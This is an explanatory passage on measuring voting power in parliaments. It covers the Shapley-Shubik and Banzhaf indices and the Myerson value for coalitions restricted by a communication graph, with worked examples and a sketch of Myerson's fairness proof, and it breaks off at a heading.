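# Measuring voting power when only connected coalitions can form: the Myerson value

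## Weighted voting, pivotal parties and graphs

Voting power is the ability of a member of a voting body to affect what the body decides. The member may be a party in a parliament, a shareholder in a company or a country's delegate in a council, and its power often differs a good deal from its share of the votes. A power index is a formula that measures this ability. The best known, the Shapley-Shubik index, measures how often a party turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and it assumes that any combination of parties can form. This is a strong assumption for many parliaments, since parties at opposite ends of the political spectrum may refuse to work together unless a party from the middle joins them. The Myerson value applies the same calculation to a parliament in which some parties can cooperate only through others. The economist Roger Myerson introduced it in 1977.

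Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the worry that power may not be proportional to votes back to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787. Martin feared that the large states would hold a disproportionate share of power in the House of Representatives, and he attempted a rough measurement. He was right that seat counts are not a reliable measure of power in general, but wrong about the House, because if each of the 13 states had voted as a bloc, their power would have been almost exactly proportional to their seats.

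### Winning and losing coalitions

A coalition is any set of parties, including the empty set and the whole parliament. A simple game specifies which coalitions win and which lose. Shapley (1954), in *Simple Games*, described these as games in which a coalition "either wins outright or is completely impotent". The empty coalition loses, the coalition of all parties wins, and adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one.

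Most parliamentary examples are weighted voting games, in which each party has a number of votes and a coalition wins if its members' votes add up to at least a quota. The notation [q; w1, ..., wn] gives the quota first and then each party's votes. Take [51; 40, 20, 40], a parliament of 100 seats with parties A, B and C. No party reaches 51 alone, but any two reach it together. B has half as many seats as A or C, but every party needs exactly one partner to win, so the voting rule gives all three the same opportunities. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, makes the same point with a council whose members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes. Both bodies have the same winning coalitions as [2; 1, 1, 1], so they are the same game for measuring power.

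Some simple games cannot be represented by weights and a quota. Napel gives an example with six players, in which a coalition wins if it contains both members of at least one of the pairs AB, CD and EF. AB and CDEF win, while ACE and BDF lose. The two winning coalitions together contain each player once, as do the two losing ones, so their total weights would be equal and no quota could separate them. The procedure for amending the Canadian constitution also cannot be represented by weights and a quota.

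In what follows, the quota q is always more than half of all the votes. Two coalitions with no member in common can therefore never both win, because together they would need at least 2q votes, which is more than the parliament has. With a lower quota both could win, and XYZ Homework's open textbook *Math in Society* warns that nothing would then get decided. Some parliaments do, however, let a minority set up a committee of inquiry, as Napel notes.

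When the quota is above half, both sides of a vote can fall short of it. In the second example, [51; 30, 15, 20, 35] for parties A, B, C and D, A and C together have 50 seats and B and D have the other 50, so neither pair can pass anything. The only winning pairs are AD, with 65 seats, and CD, with 55. Any three parties also win.

Listing every winning coalition soon becomes tedious, but the minimal winning coalitions, which lose if any member leaves, are enough. In the second example, these are AD, CD and ABC. ABD also wins, but it is not minimal because it still wins without B. Adding members to the minimal winning coalitions in every possible way gives the full list.

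A null party is never pivotal, meaning that its joining never turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and it belongs to no minimal winning coalition. In the game [10; 7, 4, 3, 3, 1], from Airiau's *Cooperative Games Lecture 8*, the minimal winning coalitions are the first player with any one of the next three, and those three together, so the fifth player is null despite having a vote. A veto party belongs to every winning coalition, which means that all the other parties together fall short of the quota. The permanent members of the UN Security Council are the standard example. Napel observes that, if one ignores abstentions, the Council's rule amounts to a quota of 39, with seven votes for each of the five permanent members and one for each of the ten others. Without one permanent member, the rest have 38. Neither [51; 40, 20, 40] nor [51; 30, 15, 20, 35] has a null party or a veto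 party, so every party in them has some power and none is indispensable.

### The Shapley-Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published their index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). They were thinking about how to design legislatures, and warned that the mathematics of a voting system can easily hide a bias its designers didn't intend.

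Suppose the parties join a coalition one at a time, in random order, until all of them are in. The coalition starts out losing and ends up winning. Since new members never make a winning coalition lose, exactly one party in each order, called the pivotal party, turns the coalition from losing to winning. A party's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all orders in which it is pivotal, so the indices of all parties add up to 1.

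In [51; 40, 20, 40], the three parties can join in six orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. Any two parties win, so the second to join is always pivotal. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of 1/3, even though B has 20 seats and the others have 40.

For more parties, writing out orders is wasteful, because many of them differ only in ways that do not matter. Fix a party i and a losing coalition S of s other parties that i would turn into a winning one. Party i is pivotal whenever exactly the members of S come before it. Those s parties can arrive in s! different sequences, where s! means s × (s − 1) × ... × 1 and 0! equals 1. The n − s − 1 parties that come after i can arrive in (n − s − 1)! sequences. So S accounts for s!(n − s − 1)! of the n! possible orders, and the index is

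index of i = sum of s!(n − s − 1)!/n! over all coalitions S that i turns from losing into winning.

Kurz and Napel (2018) point out in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value* that the sum runs over at most 2^(n−1) coalitions instead of n! orders. With ten parties, that is at most 512 coalitions instead of 3,628,800 orders.

In the four-party example, the weight is 6/24 when s is 0 or 3, and 2/24 when s is 1 or 2. The remaining step is to find, for each party, the losing coalitions that become winning when it joins.

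| Party | Votes | Losing coalitions the party turns into winning ones | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | D, BC, BD | 6/24 |
| B | 15 | AC | 2/24 |
| C | 20 | D, AB, BD | 6/24 |
| D | 35 | A, C, AB, AC, BC | 10/24 |

All the coalitions in the third column have one or two members, so each adds 2/24. A and C have equal power, although A has 50 per cent more seats, because either can replace the other in any coalition without changing the result. B has only five fewer seats than C but a third of its power, because it is pivotal only when it joins A and C, which together hold 50 seats, one short of the quota. D has 35 per cent of the seats and almost 42 per cent of the power.

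Napel describes the usual explanation for why the order of joining matters even though the final vote is a simple yes or no. Support for a motion builds gradually, starting with the most enthusiastic parties. The pivotal party is the least enthusiastic of those whose support the motion needs, so it can extract concessions on the details. If nothing is known about future issues, every order of enthusiasm is equally likely.

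Kurz and Napel show that the index does not depend on everyone voting yes in the end, an assumption that the story appears to require and that critics objected to as early as 1957. They let each party vote yes or no in turn, and count a party as pivotal if its vote either secures the majority or puts it out of reach. The probability of being pivotal then equals the Shapley-Shubik index in every game if and only if the votes are exchangeable, meaning that the probability that exactly the parties in a given set vote yes depends only on the size of the set. Parties may influence one another, but the far left and the far right must be just as likely to be the only two parties voting yes as any two neighbours are.

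Researchers dispute whether a measure of power should ignore preferences in this way. Defenders usually argue that the index describes the voting rule itself, before anyone knows the issues or alliances. Napel concedes that the index may help little in predicting a particular vote.

### The Banzhaf index

The main alternative counts coalitions instead of orders. The geneticist and psychiatrist Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946, but it was largely forgotten until the American lawyer John Banzhaf independently proposed it in 1965. Banzhaf wanted to know whether weighted voting could satisfy "one person, one vote", and later applied his method to the Electoral College in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*.

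A party's Banzhaf index is the fraction of the 2^(n−1) coalitions of the other parties that it would turn from losing to winning by joining. Every coalition counts equally, whatever its size. The index is also the probability that the party is decisive if each of the others votes by tossing a fair coin. In [51; 40, 20, 40], each party is pivotal for two of four coalitions, so each has an index of 1/2. In the four-party example, the indices are 3/8, 1/8, 3/8 and 5/8 (third column of the table). These do not add up to 1, so many authors divide them by their total, which gives 3/12, 1/12, 3/12 and 5/12.

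Those are exactly the Shapley-Shubik figures, but only because there are so few parties. With four parties, the Shapley-Shubik formula gives coalitions of one and two the same weight, and the other sizes don't matter because no party wins alone or has a veto. With five parties, the two indices can differ. In Napel's example [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the Shapley-Shubik index is 9/20 for the largest party, 1/5 for the second and 7/60 for each of the small ones, while the scaled Banzhaf figures are 11/25, 1/5 and 3/25. Staudacher, Kóczy and colleagues (2021), in *Computing Power Indices for Weighted Voting Games via Dynamic Programming*, obtain identical results for [6; 4, 3, 1, 1, 1] because the two sets of weights describe the same game.

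The two indices differ because the Shapley-Shubik formula weights each pivotal move by the size of the coalition the party joins. With five parties, joining a coalition of one or three counts 1/20, and joining a coalition of two counts 1/30. Five of the largest party's eleven pivotal moves carry the higher weight, compared with one of a small party's three. The difference is slight here, and in any weighted voting game both indices rank the parties in the same order and never give a party with more votes less power. Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley nevertheless reported striking differences between the indices in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, where they compared the underlying axioms and studied games with ever larger numbers of small voters.

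Felsenthal and Machover think that the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices measure different things. Banzhaf and Penrose wanted to measure influence, the chance that one's vote changes the result. The Shapley-Shubik index comes from cooperative game theory, where it measures a party's expected share of a fixed prize. Shares of a prize add up to 1, but influence has no fixed total, so Felsenthal and Machover object to careless use of the scaled Banzhaf figures. Their example compares [3; 1, 1, 1, 0] with [3; 1, 1, 1, 1]. When the fourth voter gains a vote, the first voter's chance of being decisive rises from 1/4 to 3/8, but the first voter's scaled figure falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Reading the scaled figure as influence would wrongly suggest that the first voter had lost some.

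### Links, paths and components

Both indices depend only on which coalitions win. To record which parties can work together, one needs a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. Here the points are parties, and a line, or link, means that two parties can cooperate directly. Links have no direction: if A can cooperate with B, then B can cooperate with A. Suppose the four parties of the second example stand in order from left to right and each can cooperate directly only with its neighbours:

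```
A (30) ——— B (15) ——— C (20) ——— D (35)
```

Four parties could have six links between them, and this graph has three. A path is a chain of links from one party to another, such as the one from A through B to C. A coalition is connected if a path joins every two of its members without leaving the coalition. ABC is connected because B links A and C, which have no link of their own. AC and ACD are not connected, because every path from A to C or D runs through B, which is outside both coalitions. A single party counts as connected. Of the 15 coalitions with at least one member, ten are connected on this line, and the other five are AC, AD, BD, ABD and ACD.

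A coalition that is not connected splits into components, which are its maximal connected parts. For example, ACD has the components A and CD, and ABD has AB and D. A connected coalition is its own only component. The whole parliament can also split if the graph has too few links. In a four-party example in *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value* (2026), parties 1 and 2 form one component and parties 3 and 4 form the other.

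*Monotonicity of Power in Weighted Voting Games with Restricted Communication* (Napel, Nohn and Alonso-Meijide, 2012) discusses a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing party in a row. Leaving out the link between the two wings means presuming only that they will never support a proposal together unless the centrists support it as well. The wings can still talk to each other, and may well vote for the same bill.

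Both worked examples conflict with that presumption if their parties are ordered alphabetically from left to right. The calculation for [51; 40, 20, 40] includes a winning coalition of A and C without B, and the one for [51; 30, 15, 20, 35] includes a winning coalition of A and D without B or C. If the two outer parties will not act without a party between them, the values of 1/3 for each party and 10/24 for D are calculated partly from coalitions that cannot form.

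## Calculating the Myerson value step by step

To leave out coalitions that cannot form, one first changes the list of winning coalitions by splitting each coalition into its connected components and adding up what the components are worth. One then calculates the Shapley-Shubik index of the resulting voting game as before.

### The restricted game

Let v(S) be 1 if coalition S wins and 0 if it loses. Call the graph g, and let S/g stand for the components into which g splits S. The restricted game, v/g, gives each coalition the total worth of its components:

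v/g(S) = sum of v(T) over all components T in S/g.

In the four-party example, [51; 30, 15, 20, 35] on the line A–B–C–D, the coalition AD has two components, A with 30 seats and D with 35. Both lose, so v/g(AD) is 0, even though together they have 65 seats. ACD still wins, because its component CD has 55 seats and is worth 1. The sum of the components' values can't exceed 1, because with a quota above half the seats, at most one component can reach it. A coalition therefore wins the restricted game exactly when one of its components reaches the quota. Feinberg (1998), in *An Incomplete Cooperation Structure for a Voting Game Can Be Strategically Stable*, words the condition differently, saying that a coalition wins if it contains a connected winning coalition.

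Seven coalitions in the four-party example have at least 51 seats, and two of them stop winning.

| Coalition | Seats | Components | Restricted game |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 65 | A (30), D (35) | loses |
| CD | 55 | CD (55) | wins |
| ABC | 65 | ABC (65) | wins |
| ABD | 80 | AB (45), D (35) | loses |
| ACD | 85 | A (30), CD (55) | wins |
| BCD | 70 | BCD (70) | wins |
| ABCD | 100 | ABCD (100) | wins |

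ABD loses even though it holds 80 of the 100 seats, because only C connects D to A and B. Of the original minimal winning coalitions AD, CD and ABC, only CD and ABC remain. C belongs to both, so it is now a veto party.

If every disconnected coalition counted as losing, a party could turn a winning coalition into a losing one by joining it. For example, CD wins by itself, but ACD would lose because it is disconnected. Álvarez-Mozos, Hellman and Winter (2013), in *Spectrum value for coalitional games*, warn that under this rule new members can hurt a coalition and some parties may end up with negative values. In the four-party example, A would get zero because the loss it causes by joining CD would cancel out its contribution to BC. B would get 8/24, three quarters of it for reconnecting ACD, even though ACD already contains the winning coalition CD. Splitting coalitions into components avoids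 this problem. A new member can enlarge or merge components but cannot break one up, so a winning coalition stays winning.

### Three parties on a line

The Myerson value is the Shapley-Shubik index of the restricted game. Myerson derived it in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* by defining a fair allocation of payoffs and proving that only one rule meets that definition. The formula is the same as for the Shapley-Shubik index, except that the sum for party i runs over the coalitions S that i turns from losing into winning in the restricted game.

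All n! orders of joining still count equally, and S need not be connected, but the pivotal party is now the one whose arrival completes a connected majority. Napel and colleagues describe parties joining one by one in random order, each bringing all its links to the parties already there. If A and C join first in the three-party example, they remain separate until B arrives and connects them.

These are the six orders for [51; 40, 20, 40] on the line A–B–C:

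| Order | First two parties | Pivotal without the graph | Pivotal on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | connected, 60 seats | B | B |
| ACB | apart, 40 seats each | C | B |
| BAC | connected, 60 seats | A | A |
| BCA | connected, 60 seats | C | C |
| CAB | apart, 40 seats each | A | B |
| CBA | connected, 60 seats | B | B |

B is pivotal in four of the six orders, and A and C are pivotal in one each. The Myerson value is therefore 2/3 for B and 1/6 each for A and C, whereas the Shapley-Shubik index gave each party 1/3. B has four times the power of either neighbour, although it has only half as many seats.

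The seat numbers don't matter here, as long as no party has a majority alone and any two have one together. An outer party is pivotal only if the middle party alone has joined before it. If only the other outer party has joined, the two have no link and can't form a coalition. If both others have joined, they have already won. *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value* uses this reasoning to show that an outer party on such a line can get at most 1/6, so it would gain by moving close enough to the other outer party to form a link.

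Dropping the orders that pass through a disconnected coalition gives a different index, the spectrum value of Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues. Each new party must then stand immediately to the left or right of those already in. Only 2^(n−1) orders meet this condition, and with three parties they are ABC, BAC, BCA and CBA. B is pivotal in two of these four, so its spectrum value is 1/2. Its Myerson value is higher because ACB and CAB also count, and B is pivotal in both, since A and C cannot form a coalition until it arrives.

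### Four parties on a line

With four parties, it is quicker to find the losing coalitions that each party turns into winning ones. Each coalition of one or two parties again has a weight of 2/24, and each coalition of three has a weight of 6/24.

| Party | Seats | Losing coalitions the party turns into winning ones | Myerson value | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | BC | 2/24 | 6/24 |
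| B | 15 | AC | 2/24 | 2/24 |
| C | 20 | D, AB, AD, BD, ABD | 14/24 | 6/24 |
| D | 35 | C, AC, BC | 6/24 | 10/24 |

C has a fifth of the seats but more than half of the power. Its gain comes from the eight of the 24 orders in which AD or ABD was the first coalition to reach 51 seats when any coalition could form. In the order DABC, for example, A was pivotal because A and D together had 65 seats. On the line, A and D stay apart and B joins only A, so the three parties' 80 seats are split between two groups that cannot act together until C arrives, which makes C pivotal. A was pivotal in four of these eight orders and D in the other four, so each of them loses 4/24 and C gains 8/24.

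B keeps its 2/24 because its only pivotal move, joining A and C, still creates a connected coalition with 65 seats. B gains nothing from its place between A and C, because the coalition that needs a connection is AD and B has no link to D.

The same changes can be calculated from the lost coalitions alone, because the index is a weighted sum of the coalitions' values. When a coalition of k parties stops winning, each member loses (k − 1)!(n − k)!/n! and each outsider gains k!(n − k − 1)!/n!. When AD stops winning, A and D each lose 2/24, and B and C each gain 2/24. When ABD stops winning, C gains 6/24, and A, B and D each lose 2/24, which cancels B's gain from the loss of AD.

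This shortcut is most useful when a graph rules out only a few coalitions. Feinberg studies a parliament with 19 seats and eight parties, [12; 5, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 1]. Parties 1 to 6 are all linked to one another. Party 7 is linked to parties 1, 2 and 8, and party 8 is also linked to parties 2 and 3. Only two winning coalitions stop winning under this graph. In {1, 4, 5, 6, 8}, party 8 has no link to the other members, and in {3, 4, 5, 6, 7}, party 7 has none.

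For each lost coalition, a member loses 1.5/420 and an outsider gains 2.5/420. Parties 4, 5 and 6 belong to both coalitions, so each falls from 41/420 to 38/420. Party 2 belongs to neither and rises from 22/420 to 27/420. Each of the other parties belongs to one and gains 1/420. These results match the values Feinberg reports. Parties 2 and 8 have one seat each and equal Shapley-Shubik indices, but party 2 gains five times as much from the graph.

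When all parties have the same number of votes, only their places on the line can make their power differ. For simple majority voting among five such parties, Napel and colleagues calculate values of 0.08, 0.17, 0.50, 0.17 and 0.08 from left to right, compared with 0.20 each without the graph. With six parties, the two in the middle have 0.35 each, their outer neighbours 0.10 and the parties at the ends 0.05. The advantage of the centre is less regular when votes differ. In the four-party example, B and C are both inner parties, yet C has seven times B's power.

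### Adding votes and building bridges

A party can be pivotal because of its votes or because it connects other parties. Benati and Vittucci Marzetti (2021), in *Voting power on a graph connected political space*, call the first coalitional power and the second positional power. A party has coalitional power with respect to a connected coalition if the coalition is short of the quota and needs the party's votes to meet it. It has positional power with respect to a disconnected coalition if no connected part of that coalition meets the quota and adding the party makes the whole coalition connected and winning.

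In the three-party example, B has coalitional power with respect to A and with respect to C, each counting 1/6, and positional power with respect to AC, which counts 2/6. These add up to B's Myerson value of 2/3. The coalitional part, 1/3, equals B's Shapley-Shubik index, and the positional part, also 1/3, is what B gains from being in the middle.

A party can have power through its position even if it has no votes. In an example from Napel and colleagues, three parties sit on a line and play [2; 1, 0, 1], so the middle party has no votes. Without the graph, the middle party is a null player and the outer parties have 1/2 each. On the line, the outer parties have enough votes to win but cannot combine them unless the middle party joins. Only the coalition of all three wins, so each party has a value of 1/3.

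The two sources are harder to separate in the four-party example. B is pivotal only when it joins A and C. This move counts as positional because A and C are not connected until B arrives, but they have only 50 seats together, so they would need B's votes even if they were linked. When C joins A and D, the move fits neither definition, because AD and ACD are both disconnected. C adds its 20 seats to D's 35, and A plays no part. Benati and Vittucci Marzetti also use a version of the Banzhaf index that excludes such moves because the resulting coalition is not connected. The Myerson value includes them. It seems most natural to call this move coalitional, since C's votes complete the majority and its links connect no other party to D.

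*The within groups and the between groups Myerson values* (González–Arangüena, Manuel and colleagues, 2017) makes a related division of a player's value. One part reflects the profit from coalitions the player belongs to, and the other reflects the player's role as an intermediary between other players.

### Special cases

If every pair of parties is linked, every coalition is connected, so the restricted game is the same as the original game and the Myerson value equals the Shapley-Shubik index. *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) accordingly describes the Shapley-Shubik index as an a priori measure, and the Myerson value as a measure for when information about the parties' connections is available.

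The two can agree even when the graph is not complete. They agree whenever every minimal winning coalition is connected, because every other winning coalition contains a minimal one. On the four-party line, AD is the only minimal winning coalition that is not connected. Adding a link between A and D restores the original values of 6/24, 2/24, 6/24 and 10/24, even though A and C remain unlinked, as do B and D.

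A party with no links is always a component by itself, so it is null unless it has a majority alone. If the only link in [51; 40, 20, 40] is between A and B, each of them has a value of 1/2, and C has zero despite its 40 seats. Parties with links can also be null if their component has too few seats to win. Without the link between B and C, the four-party line splits into AB with 45 seats and CD with 55, so A and B are null and C and D have 1/2 each.

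If no component of the parliament reaches the quota, no coalition wins in the restricted game and every party has a value of zero. This happens in the four-party example if the only link is between A and B, since the largest component then has 45 seats. Unlike Shapley-Shubik indices, which always add up to 1, Myerson values do so only if some connected coalition wins.

When two components tie, the Myerson value depends on how the game treats a coalition with exactly half of the seats. In an example from *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value*, four equally large parties form two components, with parties 1 and 2 in one and parties 3 and 4 in the other. With a quota above half, neither pair wins and all four values are zero. The paper instead makes exactly half of the seats worth 1/2, to represent an even chance of forming a government. Party 1 then adds 1/2 whenever party 2 has joined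 before it, which happens in half of all orders, so its value is 1/4. The same goes for the other three parties, and the values add up to 1 because each component contributes 1/2. The paper's conclusions about party positions are the same under a strict majority rule.

When the quota requires every party to agree, each of the n parties has a Myerson value of 1/n if the graph connects them all and zero if it does not. The graph's shape has no other effect. Napel and colleagues consider a star, in which one party is linked to each of the others and the others have no links among themselves. The party at the centre has the same Myerson value as everyone else, even though all communication has to go through it.

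### Restricted games without weights

Once the graph has removed some coalitions, the original seat numbers no longer describe which coalitions win, but a different set of weights sometimes does. The restricted game of the three-party line is the same as [3; 1, 2, 1], and that of the four-party line is the same as [5; 1, 1, 3, 2]. In the second game, A and B each have weight 1, so they are interchangeable and have equal Myerson values, although A has twice as many seats.

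Other restricted games have no such weights. The example that Napel and colleagues give is [4; 2, 1, 1, 1, 2], with five parties in a row from A to E:

```
A (2) ——— B (1) ——— C (1) ——— D (1) ——— E (2)
```

ABC and CDE have exactly four votes each. BCD has only three, and no two neighbours have more than three, so ABC and CDE are the only minimal winning coalitions of the restricted game. AE also has four votes, but A and E are at opposite ends of the line.

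Suppose that some weights a, b, c, d and e and some quota q did describe this game. Both coalitions win, so

a + b + c ≥ q and c + d + e ≥ q.

Now take C, the heavier of A and B, and the heavier of D and E. The heavier of A and B weighs at least half of a + b, and the heavier of D and E at least half of d + e. The three parties together therefore weigh at least

c + (a + b)/2 + (d + e)/2,

which is the average of the two sums above and so is at least q. These three parties would have to win. But they include only one of A and B and only one of D and E, so they contain neither ABC nor CDE, and in the restricted game they lose. No weights and quota can meet both requirements.

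The Myerson value is still easy to calculate, because the Shapley-Shubik formula needs only a list of winning coalitions. A is pivotal when it joins BC, which has weight 1/30, and when it joins BCD or BCE, which have weight 1/20 each, so A's value is 2/15. The same calculation gives 2/15 each for B, D and E, which leaves 7/15 for C. Without the graph, A and E have 3/10 each and the three parties with one vote have 2/15 each. The graph therefore raises C's value from 2/15 to 7/15 and lowers the values of A and E, while B and D stay at 2/15.

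In a case like this, no change to the seat numbers can replace the graph. A program that accepts only a quota and a list of votes cannot calculate the Myerson value here, so larger parliaments require methods that use the links directly.

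## The two conditions that single out the Myerson value

The restricted game leaves out coalitions that cannot form, but this alone does not explain why a party's power should be measured by its Shapley-Shubik index in that game. In *Graphs and Cooperation in Games*, Myerson considered all rules that assign payoffs to the players for every possible graph, set two conditions that such a rule should meet, and proved that only the Myerson value meets both.

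Three parties can have up to three links, which makes eight possible graphs, and four parties have 64. A rule must cover all of them, even though only one describes the actual parliament, because two parties judge a link by comparing what they get with it to what they would get without it.

### Component efficiency and fairness

Let Yi(g) be the payoff of party i when the graph is g. A rule is component efficient if the members of each component of the parliament share exactly what that component can win:

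sum of Yi(g) over all parties i in C = v(C), for every component C.

In a voting game, each component is worth either 1 or 0. If the four-party line loses the link between B and C, the payoffs of C and D must add up to 1 and those of A and B to 0. The condition allows any division within a component, so C could get 1 and D 0, and A could even get 1 and B −1.

Fairness restricts the division. Write g − ij for the graph that remains when parties i and j lose their link. A rule is fair if, for every link,

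Yi(g) − Yi(g − ij) = Yj(g) − Yj(g − ij).

The two parties must gain or lose the same amount from their link. Jackson (2003), in *Allocation Rules for Network Games*, calls this condition equal bargaining power and points out that the two parties need not split what the link adds to the total. A link can add nothing to the total and still benefit both of them at the expense of others.

Many rules meet one condition and violate the other. One such rule divides a winning component's 1 equally among its members. It is component efficient, and on the line A–B–C it gives each party 1/3. But it is not fair, because if the link between B and C were cut, C would lose 1/3 and B would gain 1/6. Giving every party its Shapley-Shubik index whatever the graph is fair, because cutting a link changes nobody's payoff, but it is not component efficient, because it also rewards parties that have no links. Funaki,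 Koriyama and Nakada (2025), in *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles*, describe a family of fair rules, each of which multiplies the Myerson values by some number and adds payoffs that do not depend on the graph.

### Three parties, one link at a time

For a small parliament, the two conditions are enough to calculate every payoff without using the restricted game. In the earlier example, [51; 40, 20, 40], any two parties have a majority.

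| Links | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A–B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A–B and B–C | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| all three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Without links, each party is its own component and wins nothing. When A and B form a link, they share 1. Both had 0 before, so each gets 1/2 by fairness.

Let x be A's payoff on the line. Without the link A–B, A would have 0 and B would have 1/2 from its link with C. A therefore gains x from the link A–B, and B must gain x too, so B's payoff is 1/2 + x. The same reasoning for the link B–C gives C a payoff of x. The three payoffs add up to 1, so 3x + 1/2 = 1 and x = 1/6.

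When all three links are present, cutting any one leaves the two parties it joined with 1/6 each, so those two parties must also have equal payoffs before the cut. This holds for every pair, so each party has 1/3.

In the last two rows, cutting the link between A and C lowers each of their values by 1/6. B's value rises from 1/3 to 2/3, because the three parties still share a total of 1. Fairness does not directly limit how much the value of a third party such as B changes.

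### The proof

A component with k parties has k unknown payoffs. Component efficiency gives one equation for them, and fairness gives one for each link. Since it takes at least k − 1 links to connect k parties, there are always at least as many equations as unknowns, and there may be many more. For example, four fully linked parties have seven equations for four payoffs. One therefore has to prove both that the equations have a solution and that it is unique.

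To prove there is at most one solution, suppose that two different rules, X and Y, are both component efficient and fair. Among the graphs on which they differ, pick one with the fewest links and call it g. The graph g must have at least one link, because without links both rules give each party what it can win alone.

Take any link ij in g. The graph g − ij has fewer links, so X and Y agree on it. By fairness, the difference between the payoffs of i and j is the same in g as in g − ij, and this is true under both rules. Hence

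Xi(g) − Xj(g) = Yi(g) − Yj(g), or equivalently Xi(g) − Yi(g) = Xj(g) − Yj(g).

If X gives party i an amount d more than Y does, it also gives party j d more. The links connect every party in the component, so the difference is d for all of them. In a component C with k members, the total under X therefore exceeds the total under Y by k × d. But both totals equal v(C), so d must be 0. The same is true in every component, so X and Y agree on g, which contradicts the choice of g.

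We still have to show that the Myerson value meets both conditions, starting with component efficiency. If no component of the parliament reaches the quota, all values are zero. If one does, every connected majority lies inside it, so only its members can be pivotal. Their values therefore add up to 1, and everyone else's value is zero.

To check fairness, we compare the restricted games with and without the link ij. A coalition that lacks i or j splits into the same components in both games, so only coalitions containing both can win with the link and lose without it. By the earlier calculation from lost coalitions, each coalition that stops winning lowers the values of all its members by the same amount, so i and j gain equally from their link.

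In the three-party example, AC is the only coalition that needs the link between A and C, and A and C each lose 1/6 if it can't form. On the four-party line, CD, ACD and BCD need the link between C and D. The members of each of these coalitions lose 2/24 if it can't form, so C and D each lose 6/24 when this link is cut. Only ABC needs the link between B and C, so B and C each lose 2/24 when that link is cut.

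When a coalition becomes winning, its members' values never fall, so a new link never hurts the two parties that form it. Myerson called this property "stability" and proved it for a wide class of games.

### One voting game at a time

The usual derivation of the Shapley value, the general formula behind the Shapley-Shubik index, compares a player's payoffs across different games. Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues (2018), in *Game-theoretic Network Centrality*, list its four axioms. The players share the whole worth of the coalition of all players, their payoffs do not depend on their names, and a player who never contributes anything gets nothing. The fourth axiom, additivity, requires that when two games are combined by adding each coalition's worth in one to its worth in the other, each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs in the two games.

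Additivity is awkward for voting because the sum of two voting games is not a simple game, in which every coalition either wins or loses. In the sum, the coalition of all parties is worth 2, and a coalition that wins in only one of the two games is worth 1. Anyone who uses additivity to justify a power index for parliaments would therefore have to accept an assumption about games that don't represent parliamentary votes.

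Myerson's proof avoids this. It changes the graph but keeps the votes and the quota fixed, so it applies within a single voting game. The fairness step subtracts one restricted game from another, but only to calculate with a known formula, and it requires no assumption about how a rule should treat the difference. On the complete graph, the theorem also provides a separate justification for the Shapley-Shubik index.

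The proof, however, requires the two conditions to hold even on graphs that may never exist. To determine the payoffs on the four-party line, they must hold on all eight graphs that can be made by keeping or cutting its three links, including the graph with no links. Someone who finds fairness plausible for the parliament as it is, but not for one in which most parties have stopped talking, cannot use the proof.

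### Balanced contributions

Three years after the original theorem, Myerson, in *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules*, extended it to meetings of more than two players and to payoffs that players cannot transfer to one another. He also gave another condition that leads to the same value. A party may threaten to break one link, but it may also threaten to withdraw from all of its links at once. Write g − i for the graph without any of party i's links. A rule has balanced contributions if, for any two parties i and j, whether or not they have a link,

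Yi(g) − Yi(g − j) = Yj(g) − Yj(g − i).

Player i must lose as much when j withdraws as j loses when i withdraws. On the three-party line, if B withdraws, no links remain and A falls from 1/6 to 0. If A withdraws, B falls from 2/3 to 1/2, so each loses 1/6 when the other withdraws. The losses can also be negative. A and C are rivals for B's support, so if C withdraws, A rises from 1/6 to 1/2, and C gains just as much if A withdraws.

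Balanced contributions imply fairness. Rearranging the condition gives

Yi(g) − Yj(g) = Yi(g − j) − Yj(g − i).

Suppose that i and j first cut the link between them. That link disappears anyway when either of them withdraws completely, so the right-hand side stays the same. The difference between their payoffs is therefore the same with or without the link, as fairness requires. Because the Myerson value has balanced contributions, it is the only component-efficient rule with this property.

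Fairness alone does not imply balanced contributions. Funaki and colleagues discuss a rule, proposed by René van den Brink and colleagues in 2012, that gives each player its Myerson value plus an equal share of whatever the components fail to win. The rule is fair because everyone receives the same extra amount. On the three-party line, however, if B withdrew, no connected majority would remain, and A would get a third of the unclaimed prize, which is 1/6 more than it had before. If A withdrew, B would still lose 1/6.

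### What the parties divide

Component efficiency is easiest to understand if a win is a prize of fixed size, such as a set of cabinet posts or a budget, which the winners can divide in any proportion. It fits policy less well, because the same law applies to everyone and one party's satisfaction with it need not reduce another's.

Even with a prize, the condition raises a difficulty, because Myerson assumes that connected players will form the largest coalition they can coordinate, and a parliament seldom forms a government of every party that could take part. On the three-party line, the largest coalition is all three parties, and C has a value of 1/6 even though A and B can govern without it. It seems better to treat the values as the shares parties can expect before anyone knows which majority will form.

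Jackson questions the main argument for component efficiency, which is that a component would walk away from any agreement that gave it less than it could win by itself. Smaller groups can walk away too. On the line, A and B together receive 5/6 but could win 1 without C. Extending the condition to all coalitions would leave only the payoffs 0, 1 and 0 on the line, and no division at all in the simplest majority game, where all three parties are linked. Each of the three pairs would then have to receive 1, but every party belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' payoffs add up to only 2.

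One can avoid these problems by treating the value as a probability of being pivotal instead of a share. Component efficiency then follows because each order has one pivotal party, and fairness follows from counting coalitions. But this means the two conditions no longer give an independent reason to use the value, and the case for it rests entirely on the assumption that parties join in random order.

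### Why two parties should gain equally

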